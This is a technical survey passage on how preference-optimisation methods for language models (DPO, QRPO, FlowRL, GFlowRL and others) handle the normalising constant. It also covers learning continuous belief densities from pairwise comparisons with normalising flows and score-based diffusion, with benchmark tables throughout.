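| Data and method | AlpacaEval 2.0 win rate, adjusted for length | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, DPO | 17.4% | 7.55 |
| Pairs, EPA | 19.2% | 7.71 |
| Four responses, no mismatched responses | 17.3% | 7.50 |
| Four responses, EPA | 22.0% | 7.58 |
| Pairs, DPO with a margin | 22.3% | 7.67 |
| Pairs, EPA with a margin | 23.0% | 7.68 |

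The margin in the last two rows is a constant added to the rejected response's reward, which forces a larger gap between that reward and the chosen response's. Adding the margin to DPO improves its AlpacaEval score more than switching to EPA does, and its MT-Bench score slightly less. When both methods use the margin, they score nearly the same on both tests. With four responses per prompt, going from two mismatched responses to eight raised the AlpacaEval score to 24.5% but lowered the MT-Bench score to 7.19. For each method, the researchers reported whichever of three saved versions of the model did best on MT-Bench. They describe EPA's extra computing and memory use as a major handicap.

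Both research teams also tested noise contrastive alignment (NCA), a rival method, on UltraFeedback pairs with a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. Hong, Zhang and colleagues found that DPO scored higher than NCA on MT-Bench (7.55 to 7.39), while Guo and colleagues found that it scored lower (5.52 to 6.03). Differences of a few tenths of a point on this benchmark therefore depend heavily on how the models are trained and evaluated, and the gap between EPA and DPO is smaller than that.

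## Objectives in which the constant does not cancel

DPO can ignore β log Z(x) because it subtracts the implicit rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Much feedback concerns only one response, such as a user's thumbs-up, a rater's score of 7 out of 10, or a record of whether the model's code passed its tests. Fitting the KL-penalised optimum directly to such scores requires a value for β log Z(x).

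### The constant as a threshold

For a single response, the exact solution can be rearranged as

β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) = r(x, y) − β log Z(x).

Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, describe regression as the most straightforward way to train on this equation. Regression adjusts π to reduce the squared difference between the two sides. The left side is quick to compute and the data include the reward, but Z(x) is the average of exp(r(x, y)/β) over everything the reference model might write, including responses that nobody has scored.

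Training starts from the reference model, where the left side is zero, so the regression raises the probability of responses whose reward exceeds β log Z(x) and lowers the probability of the rest. Suppose a response earns 1 if it passes a test and 0 if it fails, the reference model passes 10% of the time, and β is 0.1. Then Z(x) = 0.1 · e^10 + 0.9, which is about 2,204, and β log Z(x) is 0.77. Passing responses should become almost 10 times as probable and failing ones about 1/2,204 as probable, which gives a pass rate of 99.96%.

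With a constant of 0 instead of 0.77, the targets would make passing responses 22,026 times as probable, and the probabilities would total 2,204. With a constant of 1.5, the regression would lower the probability of every response in the data, including those that passed.

If the data has two scored responses to each prompt, the developer can subtract one equation from the other. REBEL does this by fitting the difference in implicit reward to the difference in score. Like DPO, it treats scores of 0.9 and 0.8 the same as scores of 0.2 and 0.1. Matrenok and colleagues object that both responses may be better than what the model currently writes, in which case training should raise the probability of both. They add that a fixed target for each response prevents the drift described in the previous section, where the probabilities of the chosen and rejected responses fall together.

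### Learning the constant from the prompt

Direct Reward Optimisation (DRO), which Richemond and colleagues proposed in 2024, trains a second network, V(x), to supply the constant. Both networks learn from the same loss,

(r(x, y) − V(x) − β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)))².

If the loss is zero for every possible response, then π = π_ref · exp((r − V)/β). These probabilities must sum to one, so V(x) = β log Z(x).

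Real data covers far fewer responses. With one scored response per prompt, a V that can take any value for each prompt can equal the reward. The loss is then zero with π equal to π_ref, and the language model learns nothing. With several responses per prompt, the best V(x) is the average of r minus the implicit reward over those responses. The remaining loss is the variance of that difference, and adding a constant to the rewards doesn't change it. V(x) therefore preserves the level of the scores only because one network computes it for all prompts and can't fit each one separately. In effect, the network learns what score to expect for each kind of prompt.

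Faye, Azzag and Lebbah (2025), in *Value-Free Policy Optimization via Reward Partitioning*, argue that training the two networks together is unstable. In their experiments, models trained with DRO kept moving away from the reference model, most of all Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B.

### FlowRL and the random constant

In *FlowRL*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2025) use a learned constant to train models on mathematics and programming. They argue that the usual reinforcement learning methods settle on a few dominant ways of solving a problem, and they want a model that keeps all the good ones in proportion to their weights. Their target, π_ref · exp(15s) divided by its total, has the form of the KL-penalised optimum with β = 1/15. The model writes eight answers to each question, and s is an answer's reward minus the group's mean, divided by the group's standard deviation.

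The loss for an answer of T tokens is

(log Z(x) + (1/T) · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − 15s)².

A three-layer network reads the language model's average internal state for the question and outputs log Z(x). Dividing by T stops long answers from producing huge gradients. Zhu and colleagues report that in mathematics FlowRL beat PPO by 5.1% on average, and beat group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method that scores each answer relative to its group, by 10.0%.

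Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), two of whom also worked on FlowRL, argue in *GFlowRL* that the learned constant contributes almost nothing. They reason that the language model starts with billions of trained parameters and needs only small changes, whereas the constant's network starts from random values and has a few hundred steps to learn. To test this, they replaced the network's output with a fresh random number at every step, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 1 to match the learned values. Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks was 36.19% with the random constant and 35.61% with the learned one. The learned constant gave no clear advantage, but the result doesn't show that noise is better, since each version scored higher on three of the six benchmarks.

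The policy gradient explains why a random constant can be harmless. The gradient of the squared loss, ignoring the division by T, is proportional to

(log Z(x) + log(π/π_ref) − r/β) · ∇ log π(y | x).

If the model being trained writes the responses, the constant acts as a baseline, so it doesn't affect the average gradient. This is only approximately true for FlowRL, which divides by length and reuses responses for several updates. The argument doesn't apply to a fixed dataset written by other models or people, where a wrong constant pushes training in the wrong direction.

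The learned values, which averaged about 0.5, were also far from the true constant. If half the answers to a question are correct, the standardised rewards are 1 and −1, and the true log Z(x), without the division by T, is log(½e^15 + ½e^−15), or 14.3. At any point in training, the squared loss is lowest when the learned value equals the average of 15s − (1/T) · log(π/π_ref), which starts at zero because standardised rewards average zero. This average would approach the true constant only as the language model approached its own optimum.

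### The group average

GFlowRL drops the extra network and uses that kind of average directly. For each prompt, it estimates log Z(x) as the mean of r/β − log(π/π_ref) over the group of responses the model has just generated. Multiplied by β, this mean is a sample estimate of the KL-penalised objective, which by the earlier identity equals β log Z(x) − β · KL(π ‖ π*). The estimate of log Z(x) is therefore too low on average until π reaches the optimum π*, where it is exact. Liu and colleagues prove that the optimum is a fixed point of their method without length normalisation, but they do not prove that training will reach it.

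GFlowRL also clips, or limits, the bracket in the loss for responses where it is unusually large. The accuracies for the same 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| GRPO | 32.5% |
| FlowRL, learned constant | 35.6% |
| FlowRL, random constant | 36.2% |
| GFlowRL without clipping | 37.0% |
| GFlowRL | 40.9% |

Clipping accounts for 3.9 of the 5.3 points of accuracy by which GFlowRL beat FlowRL, so the better constant explains at most the remaining 1.4. The evidence that it improves stability is stronger. In FlowRL's published training log, the gradient's size exceeded a million in 55 of 421 steps, while GFlowRL's gradients stayed small even without clipping. FlowRL also failed to converge on two larger models, with 30 and 235 billion parameters, that GFlowRL trained successfully.

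Both methods divide the log-probability ratio by length, which changes the target. Liu and colleagues show that if every response had L tokens, the model would move towards the optimum for β/L instead of β. If lengths differ, the constant no longer scales all responses equally. Liu and colleagues accept this distortion for the sake of stability, and say that lengths vary only modestly within a group on reasoning tasks.

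### Why rare rewards spoil a sampled estimate

Z(x) is the average of exp(r/β) over responses from the reference model, so a developer can estimate it by drawing n responses from that model, scoring them and averaging exp(r/β). In the pass-or-fail example with β = 0.1, each passing response contributes 22,026 to this average and each failing one contributes 1. If the developer draws eight responses, there is a 43% chance that all of them fail, in which case the estimate of β log Z(x) is 0 instead of 0.77. If one of the eight passes, the estimate is 0.79. If the true pass rate were 1%, the correct value would be 0.54, but the estimate would be 0 about 92% of the time and at least 0.79 otherwise.

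The problem is worse for rewards without an upper limit. Suppose they follow a standard normal distribution and β is again 0.1. The average of exp(10r) then depends mostly on rewards near 10, because the product of exp(10r) and the probability density of r peaks there. A reward above 10 occurs about once in 10^23 responses. The true value of β log Z(x) is 5, but an estimate cannot exceed the highest reward in the sample, which is typically about 3.2 for a thousand responses. Matrenok and colleagues calculate that a reasonably precise estimate of Z(x) would take about 10^40 samples.

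Faye and colleagues propose to avoid both the second network and new samples. Their method, Reward Partitioning Optimization (RPO), uses the responses already in the dataset and computes

Ẑ(x) = Σ π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β),

where the sum runs over the recorded responses to x. This is the full sum for Z(x) with nearly all its terms missing, not a sample average. The target probabilities, π_ref · exp(r/β)/Ẑ, total one over the recorded responses, so a model that matched them exactly could never write anything else. If a prompt has only one recorded response, its target probability is one whatever its reward.

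The experiments used UltraFeedback, with scores standardised across the dataset. On new prompts from UltraFeedback, GPT-4o preferred RPO's responses to DRO's between 84% and 90% of the time, depending on the model. On four other benchmarks, it preferred them between 49.7% and 59.5% of the time. Removing the estimated constant lowered RPO's win rate against ordinary fine-tuning by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

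In another test, keeping only a quarter of the responses per prompt lowered the same win rate by 3 to 4 points, but keeping three quarters raised it slightly for all six models. UltraFeedback has four responses per prompt, so a quarter leaves about one, and with one response the reward drops out of the formula. RPO still won at least 78% of comparisons, which suggests that either the software differs from the printed formula or the rewards contribute little to these win rates.

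### Replacing the constant with the mean reward

Kimi K1.5 and Kimi K2 use the mean reward of the sampled responses as a simpler substitute for β log Z(x). When β is large, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, so Z(x) is close to one plus the mean reward divided by β, and β log Z(x) is close to the mean reward. The approximation fails for smaller β.

Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out what the method does then. Policy mirror descent repeats the KL-penalised step many times, each time with the latest model as the reference model. The substitution affects every step. For a model that starts with a 10% pass rate, one step gives:

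| β | β log Z(x) | Mean reward | Pass rate with exact constant | Pass rate with mean reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.159 | 0.1 | 23.2% | 22.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.770 | 0.1 | 99.96% | 74.6% |

With β = 0.1, the mean reward gives targets that no model can meet. Passing responses would have to become e^9, or about 8,100, times as probable while failing ones kept 37% of their probability, so the model's probabilities would total 811 instead of one. Minimising the squared loss therefore produces a compromise, for which Xu and colleagues derive a formula. In this example, passing responses become 7.5 times as probable and failing ones keep 28% of their probability. With the exact constant, failing responses would keep 0.05%.

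The compromise is also the exact solution to a different problem. It maximises the average reward minus the usual KL penalty and minus a second penalty proportional to

average of (π(y | x)/π_old(y | x) − 1)² over responses drawn from π_old,

where π_old is the model at the start of the step. This quantity, the χ² divergence, punishes large increases in probability more severely than the KL divergence does. With pass-or-fail rewards, its weight doesn't vanish as β shrinks, so it still restrains the model when the KL penalty has become negligible. The difference from the exact update is largest when the pass rate is low.

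A slower update can help when a step uses few samples. If all eight responses fail, the mean reward is estimated as 0 instead of 0.1, while β log Z(x) is estimated as 0 instead of 0.77, a much larger error. Xu and colleagues conclude that the mean is less sensitive to sampling error, and they report better performance than GRPO on mathematics, with greater stability and less training time. The mean reward therefore works well because it makes updates more conservative, not because it approximates β log Z(x) accurately.

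### Making the constant exact

Matrenok and colleagues instead change the reward so that its constant is known. Their method, Quantile Reward Policy Optimization (QRPO), replaces a response's reward with its quantile, the probability that a fresh response from the reference model would score no higher. A response that scores at least as high as 80% of the reference model's responses gets a reward of 0.8.

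If ties are negligible, the quantiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1, whatever the original rewards look like. For example, exactly 30% of its responses fall in the lowest 30%. The average that defines Z is therefore an integral over that interval:

Z = ∫₀¹ exp(t/β) dt = β(exp(1/β) − 1).

This value is the same for every prompt. With β = 0.1, β log Z is 0.77, so at the start of training QRPO raises a response's probability only if the response scores higher than 77% of the reference model's responses. With β = 0.01, the threshold is 95%. The pass-or-fail example also gave 0.77 because its pass rate happened to equal β.

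Changing the reward also changes the optimal policy. A response at quantile t becomes exp(t/β)/Z times as probable as under the reference model. With β = 0.1, 63% of the trained model's responses are ones that rank in the reference model's top tenth. Matrenok and colleagues liken this to best-of-n sampling with n = 1/β + 1. Here n is 11, and picking the best of 11 responses would give one from the top tenth 69% of the time.

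The developer still has to estimate the quantile by scoring some reference responses and counting how many score no higher than the training response. One rare response can't dominate this count, as it can an average of exp(r/β). With 20 reference responses, the standard error is at most about 0.11. The experiments used between 1 and 20. When the training responses came from the reference model itself, more reference scores improved the results. When they came from a stronger model, one to three were enough, because most training responses scored higher than nearly all of the reference model's responses. With a single reference response, the estimated quantile can only be 0 or 1, so the label is the result of a comparison between two responses.

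Quantiles also discard some of the information in absolute scores. Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt, or stretching the gaps between rewards, doesn't change any quantile. A poor answer to a question that the reference model nearly always gets wrong can have the same quantile as an excellent answer to an easier one. QRPO therefore measures how good a response is relative to the reference model's responses to the same prompt. This makes it safe to use with reward models trained on comparisons, whose levels are arbitrary, but it removes any meaningful difference in level between prompts.

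The formula doesn't cover pass-or-fail rewards, because they produce too many ties. At a 10% pass rate, passing responses have a quantile of 1 and failing ones a quantile of 0.9. With β = 0.1, the correct β log Z is then 0.92 rather than the formula's 0.77, and it changes with the pass rate. When rewards have few possible values, the paper directly estimates the average that defines Z.

They compared QRPO with DPO, REBEL and SimPO, a variant of DPO that uses average log-probability per token and no reference model. Each method got the same search over settings, with 225 trained models per method. The length-adjusted win rates on AlpacaEval 2.0 were:

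| Starting model and dataset | QRPO | DPO | REBEL | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, Magpie-Air | 50.6% | 47.7% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Llama 8B, UltraFeedback | 49.8% | 39.4% | 39.5% | 47.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Magpie-Air | 44.4% | 42.1% | 40.7% | 44.0% |
| Mistral 7B, UltraFeedback | 38.8% | 38.8% | 31.5% | 38.8% |

QRPO clearly led with the Llama model, but with Mistral it had little or no advantage over SimPO. In a programming test where the reward was the share of unit tests passed, QRPO raised the average from 20.9% to 32.7%, compared with 30.2% for DPO and 26.1% for REBEL.

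QRPO also behaved differently from DPO on a dataset of chosen and rejected responses. The chosen responses had an average quantile of 0.91, above the threshold of 0.77 for β = 0.1, and the rejected ones averaged 0.45, below it. The probability of the chosen responses dipped at first but then rose above its level under the reference model, while the rejected ones became less probable than under that model.

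### Telling data from noise

Statisticians met the same problem when fitting unnormalised models to data. Noise-contrastive estimation, which Gutmann and Hyvärinen introduced in 2010, fits such a model by training it to distinguish real outcomes from artificial ones drawn from a known distribution q. The loss has a binary form and a ranking form, which Ma and Collins contrasted in 2018 for models that depend on an input such as a prompt.

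The binary form shows the model one outcome at a time, real or artificial with equal probability, and asks which it is. The correct probability that y is real is p(y)/(p(y) + q(y)), or

σ(r(y) − log Z − log q(y)).

The constant doesn't cancel, so the developer can estimate it like any other parameter. In the earlier example with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, the probability of A is 0.665. If the noise gives each response a probability of one third, then A is real 66.6% of the times it appears, and the only constant that fits is 2.408, the earlier value of log Z. With many prompts, the model needs the right constant for each one.

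In the ranking form, the model has to identify the one real outcome in a set that also contains one or more artificial ones. It assigns each outcome a probability equal to that outcome's weight, exp(r)/q, divided by the total weight of the outcomes shown, so the constant cancels. With one artificial outcome and uniform noise, this is the Bradley–Terry model. Ranking therefore doesn't require the constants, but it can't be used to estimate them either.

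Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, apply the ranking form to preference learning. They treat the chosen response as a draw from the ideal model and fit a distribution proportional to μ(y | x) · exp(r̂(x, y)), where μ is a distribution that the developer can sample from and r̂ is the implicit reward. The loss for maximum likelihood is

−r̂(x, chosen) + log Z(x),

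where Z(x) is now the average of exp(r̂) over responses from μ. Estimating it from the chosen response and M samples gives, apart from a fixed number, a loss of the same form as EPA's in the previous section. With M = 1 it is the DPO loss. In this interpretation, the rejected response serves as a sample for estimating the normalising constant, and DPO makes do with one. The interpretation depends on a doubtful assumption, since the better of two responses is not generally a draw from the ideal model.

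The gradient of log Z(x) is the average gradient of r̂ over responses drawn from the fitted distribution, so the useful samples are those to which the model currently gives high implicit rewards. This suggests using such responses as the rejected ones. Contrastive divergence, an older method for training unnormalised models, finds such samples by starting a Markov chain at a real outcome and running it for a few steps.

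MC-PO, the version by Chen and colleagues, takes one step, in which it picks a rejected response from several candidates with probability proportional to exp(r̂). For candidates with implicit rewards of 1, 0 and −2, the probabilities are 0.71, 0.26 and 0.04. These probabilities change as the model learns, so training concentrates on the bad responses that the model currently overrates. Chen and colleagues report that MC-PO outperformed existing methods on standard benchmarks, and that an online version, which draws new responses from the model during training, did better still.

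### Levels against comparisons

A developer can learn from comparisons without finding the constant, but comparisons give no information about the level. A label on a single sample does, but using it requires the constant. Jourdan and Flammarion (2026) prove in *Learning Distributions from Samples and Qualities* that either kind of feedback can be strictly more informative, depending on the problem. They study samples from a distribution with unknown parameters, where each sample has a noiseless label of "good" if its log-density exceeds a threshold.

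One of their examples is the exponential distribution, with density θ · exp(−θx) for positive x. Smaller values have higher density whatever θ is, so noiseless comparisons of density reveal nothing about θ. Labels are informative because they mark a sample as good or bad according to whether its log-density is above a threshold. If the threshold is −2 and θ is 1, samples below 2 are good and samples above 2 are bad. Only one other value of θ, about 0.20, puts the boundary in the same place, and the sample average easily distinguishes the two, since it is about 1 when θ is 1 and about 4.9 when θ is 0.20. With n labelled samples, the error in θ shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, compared with 1/√n for the samples alone.

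If the threshold is unknown, each good sample is paired with a bad one. The good sample must have the higher log-density, and the threshold cancels from that comparison as the constant does in DPO. For normal and Laplace distributions, the error still shrinks at nearly the faster rate. For the exponential distribution, the pairs would show only that the smaller value has the higher density, which is true for every θ.

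## Learning continuous densities from comparisons

Jourdan and Flammarion's method needs samples from the distribution it is meant to learn, and often there are none. For example, an engineer may have a good idea of which settings of a learning algorithm are likely to work but be unable to write that belief down as a density or sample from it. To use such a belief, statisticians have to question the expert. Most existing methods ask about one variable at a time, and people are bad at judging directly how several variables vary together. Mikkola and colleagues therefore ask the expert to compare or rank complete combinations of values by how likely they are.

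The points shown to the expert, called candidates, are drawn from a distribution λ, such as a uniform distribution over a plausible range, rather than from the expert's belief density p*. Only the expert's choices, and not the candidates' positions, therefore give information about p*. In ordinary density estimation, by contrast, regions with more data points are more probable.

### Normalizing flows

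Dumoulin and colleagues could normalise their one-dimensional density by evaluating it at evenly spaced points. With 10 variables and only 20 points per variable, this method would take about 10^13 evaluations. A normalising flow avoids the calculation because its density integrates to one by construction, as a language model's probabilities sum to one.

A flow starts with a simple density p_z, usually a standard normal, and an invertible function T that moves every point z to a new point x = T(z). Suppose there is one variable and T(z) = 3 + 2z. This doubles the width of every interval but leaves the probability inside it unchanged, so the density must halve. It was 0.399 at z = 0 and becomes 0.199 at x = 3. In general, T can stretch some regions and compress others, and the change-of-variables formula gives the new log-density:

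log p(x) = log p_z(T⁻¹(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

J(x) is the matrix of derivatives of T⁻¹ at x, and the absolute value of its determinant is the factor by which T⁻¹ changes a small volume around x. In the example it is 1/2. Substituting z = T⁻¹(x) in the integral shows why the total stays at one:

∫ p_z(T⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)| dx = ∫ p_z(z) dz = 1.

This holds for every invertible T, and therefore for every setting of the network's parameters. The network builds T from a sequence of simple invertible steps whose determinants are easy to compute. A common step leaves half of the variables unchanged and rescales and shifts the other half by amounts that depend on the first. The determinant of this step is the product of the rescaling factors, and the log-determinant of T is the sum of the log-determinants of its steps.

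### A choice rule with exponential noise

Mikkola and colleagues use a random utility model in which a candidate's utility is log p* plus noise from an exponential distribution. For two candidates, with A at least as likely as B and a noise scale of 1, this gives

P(A beats B) = 1 − p*(B) / (2p*(A)).

If A is twice as likely as B, A wins 75% of the time, compared with 67% under Luce's rule. The formula uses only the ratio of the two densities, so a constant added to log p* cancels here too. As in the Plackett–Luce model, a ranking is a series of such choices.

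With exponential noise and very many candidates, the winning utility is far above every value of log p*. If the noise scale is 1, the probability that a given candidate's utility exceeds a high level u is exp(−(u − log p*)), or p* · exp(−u), so each candidate's chance of winning is proportional to its density. If the candidates are also spread evenly, choosing the winner from infinitely many of them is the same as sampling from the belief density p*.

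### Collapsing and diverging mass

A flow fitted to a few choices by maximum likelihood can fail by squeezing probability into very small regions (collapsing mass) or by placing it in distant regions that the expert considers very unlikely (diverging mass). Both failures occurred in an experiment that trained a flow on 10 rankings of points in the plane.

The fixed total doesn't prevent either failure. Suppose that p* is 0.3 at A and 0.1 at B, so A wins 83% of the time. A flow with densities of 300 at A and 100 at B, in spikes a thousandth of a unit wide, puts 40% of its probability in the two spikes and can put the rest anywhere. Another flow has densities of 0.0003 and 0.0001 at the two points and nearly all of its probability in some distant region. Both flows integrate to one and predict that A wins 83% of the time. Points that the expert never saw can gain or lose probability, just as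 uncompared responses can in a language model. The continuous case is worse in one respect, because a density, unlike a probability, has no upper limit at the compared points.

The researchers' remedy is to add a term to the training objective, which becomes

log-likelihood of the choices + sum of log p(x) over the winning candidates.

They call the new term a functional prior because it is a prior on the density itself, not on the network's parameters. It treats the winners as samples from p*. The term contains log p itself rather than a difference, so an additive constant no longer cancels. Dividing the density at every compared point by 1,000 leaves the likelihood unchanged but lowers the new term by 6.9, the logarithm of 1,000, for each winner. This directly counteracts diverging mass. The term also discourages collapse onto a few points, because it drops sharply if any winner has almost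 no density. A density with a narrow spike at every winner would still score very well, so the theory has to assume that log p is bounded.

Winners are distributed like p* only if the expert chooses from a very large number of evenly spread candidates. With few candidates, mediocre ones often win because there is nothing better to choose, so the winners are more spread out than the belief. For a standard normal belief, the winners of pairwise comparisons look roughly like samples from p* raised to the power 1/5, which is more than twice as wide. The prior therefore makes the estimate too wide. More data doesn't correct this, because each new question adds one term to the likelihood and one to the prior.

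### How well the flow recovers a known density

Mikkola and colleagues tested the method on simulated experts with known beliefs. Each expert ranked five candidates at a time and answered 100 questions per variable on the first five targets below. For comparison, the researchers used the same objective to fit a factorised normal, which gives each variable its own independent bell curve.

They measured two kinds of error. The Wasserstein distance is the average distance that probability must move to turn the estimate into the true density. For the marginal error, they found the largest difference, for each variable, between the probabilities that the two densities assign to any event involving that variable alone, then averaged these differences over the variables. The marginal error lies between 0 and 1. The number in each target's name is its number of variables.

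| Target | Wasserstein, normal | Wasserstein, flow | Marginal error, normal | Marginal error, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onemoon2D | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.21 |
| Gaussian6D | 1.74 | 1.29 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Twogaussians10D | 7.31 | 2.60 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Twogaussians20D | 11.07 | 4.55 | 0.47 | 0.08 |
| Funnel10D | 5.13 | 3.92 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| Abalone7D | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.29 |

The flow did better than the factorised normal on every measure except the marginal error for Abalone7D, a density based on measurements of shellfish. Its largest gains were on the two Twogaussians targets, each made of two elongated clouds that share a centre and differ only in how the variables correlate. A factorised normal has no correlations, so it is easy to beat on these targets. The first five tests were also favourable because the simulated experts followed the assumed choice rule exactly, and a third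 of the candidates came from a normal distribution centred on the target's true mean, which a real investigator wouldn't know.

The number of options per question made a large difference. The table gives Wasserstein distances for a fixed number of questions.

| Target | Questions | 2 options | 3 options | 5 options | 10 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onemoon2D | 100 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
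| Gaussian6D | 100 | 2.69 | 2.01 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| Funnel10D | 500 | 4.82 | 4.36 | 3.96 | 3.83 |
| Twogaussians10D | 500 | 5.47 | 3.81 | 2.57 | 2.20 |

This is partly because longer rankings contain more information. Ranking 10 candidates orders 45 pairs, and takes the expert correspondingly more effort. It is also because the prior is less wrong when the winner has beaten more rivals.

Increasing the number of rankings helped less. On Onemoon2D with five options, the distance was 0.18 after 50 rankings, 0.17 after 100 and 0.23 after 1,000. After 1,000 rankings, the learned density was very close to the target in shape but too wide, as one would expect from a prior whose influence never fades. With 25 rankings, the average distance was 0.67 and the standard deviation across runs was 1.34, so at least one run must have failed badly despite the prior.

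### A language model as the expert

In a more realistic test, the expert was Claude 3 Haiku, a small language model that Anthropic released in 2024. The researchers described a well-known California housing dataset, which has eight variables for each neighbourhood, and asked the model 220 questions, each of which was to rank five invented neighbourhoods from most to least likely. Nobody knows the model's true belief, so they compared the learned density with the real data.

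| Average of | Real data | Flow with prior | Flow without prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooms per household | 5.43 | 6.28 | 125 |
| People per household | 3.07 | 3.37 | 1,290 |
| Neighbourhood population | 1,425 | 2,869 | 22,984 |

(The original table swaps the labels of the two flows, as its caption and the text make clear.) Without the prior, the flow put so much probability on extreme values that the average household had 1,290 members. With the prior, most of the averages are reasonable, but the estimated population is twice the real figure, even though the prompt stated the correct average.

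### Why a score needs no constant

A flow pays for its fixed total with restrictions on the network, since every step must be invertible and have a manageable determinant. Mikkola, Acerbi and Klami (2025), in *Score-Based Density Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons*, take a different route, which is to learn the score. The score of a density is the gradient of its logarithm with respect to the outcome. It points in the direction in which the density rises fastest. Since log p(x) = r(x) − log Z and the gradient of a constant is zero,

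∇ log p(x) = ∇r(x).

For example, the score of a normal density with mean μ and standard deviation 1 is μ − x, which does not contain the normalising constant √(2π). A network that learns a score can have any structure, because no integral has to equal one.

Diffusion models, the standard technology for generating images, learn scores from samples. Training adds random noise to real data points and teaches a network to predict the direction back to the original points. But the data here are winners and losers of comparisons, which are not samples from p*.

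### From the winners' score to the belief's

The method starts from the density of the winners. Pick two candidates from λ, let the expert choose, and write p_w for the density of the chosen point. Then

p_w(x) = 2λ(x) · average of P(x beats x′),

where the average is over rivals x′ drawn from λ, and the 2 is there because either candidate can be the winner. Winners are available as data, so a diffusion model can learn the score of p_w.

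If the candidates are spread evenly, p_w(x) is proportional to how often x beats a random rival, and this depends on x only through its density p*(x). The two densities therefore rise and fall together, and their scores point in the same direction everywhere. Only the lengths of the two scores differ. Under the Bradley–Terry model with noise scale b, write P for the probability that x beats x′. When log p*(x) rises by a small amount, P rises by P(1 − P)/b times that amount. Averaging over rivals and dividing by the average of P gives the change in log p_w, so

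∇ log p*(x) = τ(x) · ∇ log p_w(x), with τ(x) = b · (average of P) / (average of P(1 − P)).

The researchers call τ the tempering field. If b is 1 and x has the same chance P of beating each rival, then τ is 1/(1 − P), which is 1.01 for a point that wins 1% of the time, 2 for one that wins half the time and 100 for one that wins 99% of the time. Doubling a point's density almost doubles its win rate if it rarely wins, but raises the rate only to 99.5% if it already wins 99% of the time. The density of winners is therefore much too flat around the peaks of p*, and τ corrects this by steepening the score most there.

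The earlier approximation, in which the winners' density is p* raised to a fixed power, amounts to using the same τ everywhere. Mikkola and colleagues derive the best such constant, an average of τ(x) weighted towards points where p_w is steep. They also prove a similar formula for exponential noise. If the candidates aren't spread evenly, a change of coordinates can make them so, but it requires knowing λ.

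### The sampling procedure

The first step is to train a diffusion model on pairs of winners and losers. Half the time, training replaces the loser with pure noise, so the same network also learns the score of the winners alone. Training only on winners gave visibly poorer results, because the losers show where winners are unlikely to be.

The researchers next estimate τ. The formula needs the ratio p*(x′)/p*(x), which they get by training an ordinary reward model f on the comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss. The unknown constant in f cancels in the ratio. To average over rivals, they use points generated by the diffusion model and weight each point by one over its density, so that the result represents an even spread.

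Finally, annealed Langevin dynamics produces samples from the belief. This method starts with widely scattered points and moves each one repeatedly by

x ← x + ε · τ(x) · score(x) + √(2ε) · n,

where ε is a small step size and n is a fresh draw from a standard normal. The score term pulls points uphill, and the random term keeps them from all ending up on the peaks. The score comes from the diffusion model at a high noise level to begin with, and then at progressively lower ones, 40 levels in all. Multiplying by τ is exactly right only at a noise level of zero. At higher levels it is an approximation, and the size of the error is not known.

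The reward model f estimates log p* up to a constant, so one could also run a Markov chain on f directly, without any density of winners. The researchers warn that such a fit determines the overall scale and the tails poorly. But their experiments compare the new method only with the flow, so it isn't clear how much it improves on the simpler method of running the chain on f.

### Flow against scores

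The simulated experts in these experiments followed the Bradley–Terry model and answered 1,000 pairwise questions per variable. The table compares the flow with two versions of the new method, one with the best constant factor and one with the full field τ(x).

| Target | Wasserstein: flow | Constant | Full | Marginal error: flow | Constant | Full |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onemoon2D | 1.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.54 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
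| Twomoons2D | 1.29 | 0.54 | 0.44 | 0.53 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| Ring2D | 0.87 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian4D | 6.12 | 1.69 | 1.40 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Mixturegaussians4D | 3.75 | 1.23 | 1.09 | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.22 |
| Stargaussian6D | 2.25 | 1.55 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| Mixturegaussians10D | 1.41 | 1.10 | 1.33 | 0.19 | 0.14 | 0.26 |
| Gaussian16D | 5.50 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

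On problems with up to four variables, the score method cut the Wasserstein distance by more than half. On Ring2D, the flow put many samples in the middle of the ring, where points win comparisons fairly often even though the belief density is almost zero.

On Onemoon2D, the flow's distance from the target was 1.37 after training on 2,000 pairwise comparisons. It did better on the same target in the 2024 experiments, where its distance was 0.70 with 100 pairwise comparisons and 0.25 with rankings of five. The untrained starting density was 1.85 away. The flow's prior is most wrong for pairs, and the 2024 paper reported that the estimate can become too wide when there are many questions with few options. The simulated experts also followed the rule that the score method assumes, not the flow's exponential rule. The comparison shows that the score method is much better for pairwise questions,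 but not that it would beat a flow trained on rankings.

The version with a constant factor accounts for most of the improvement and beats the flow on every target. The advantage shrinks as the number of variables grows, and on Gaussian16D the three distances are within 10% of one another. On Mixturegaussians10D the full field is worse than the constant on both measures, and its marginal error of 0.26 is also worse than the flow's 0.19. The researchers attribute this to overestimates of τ, which make the density too narrow.

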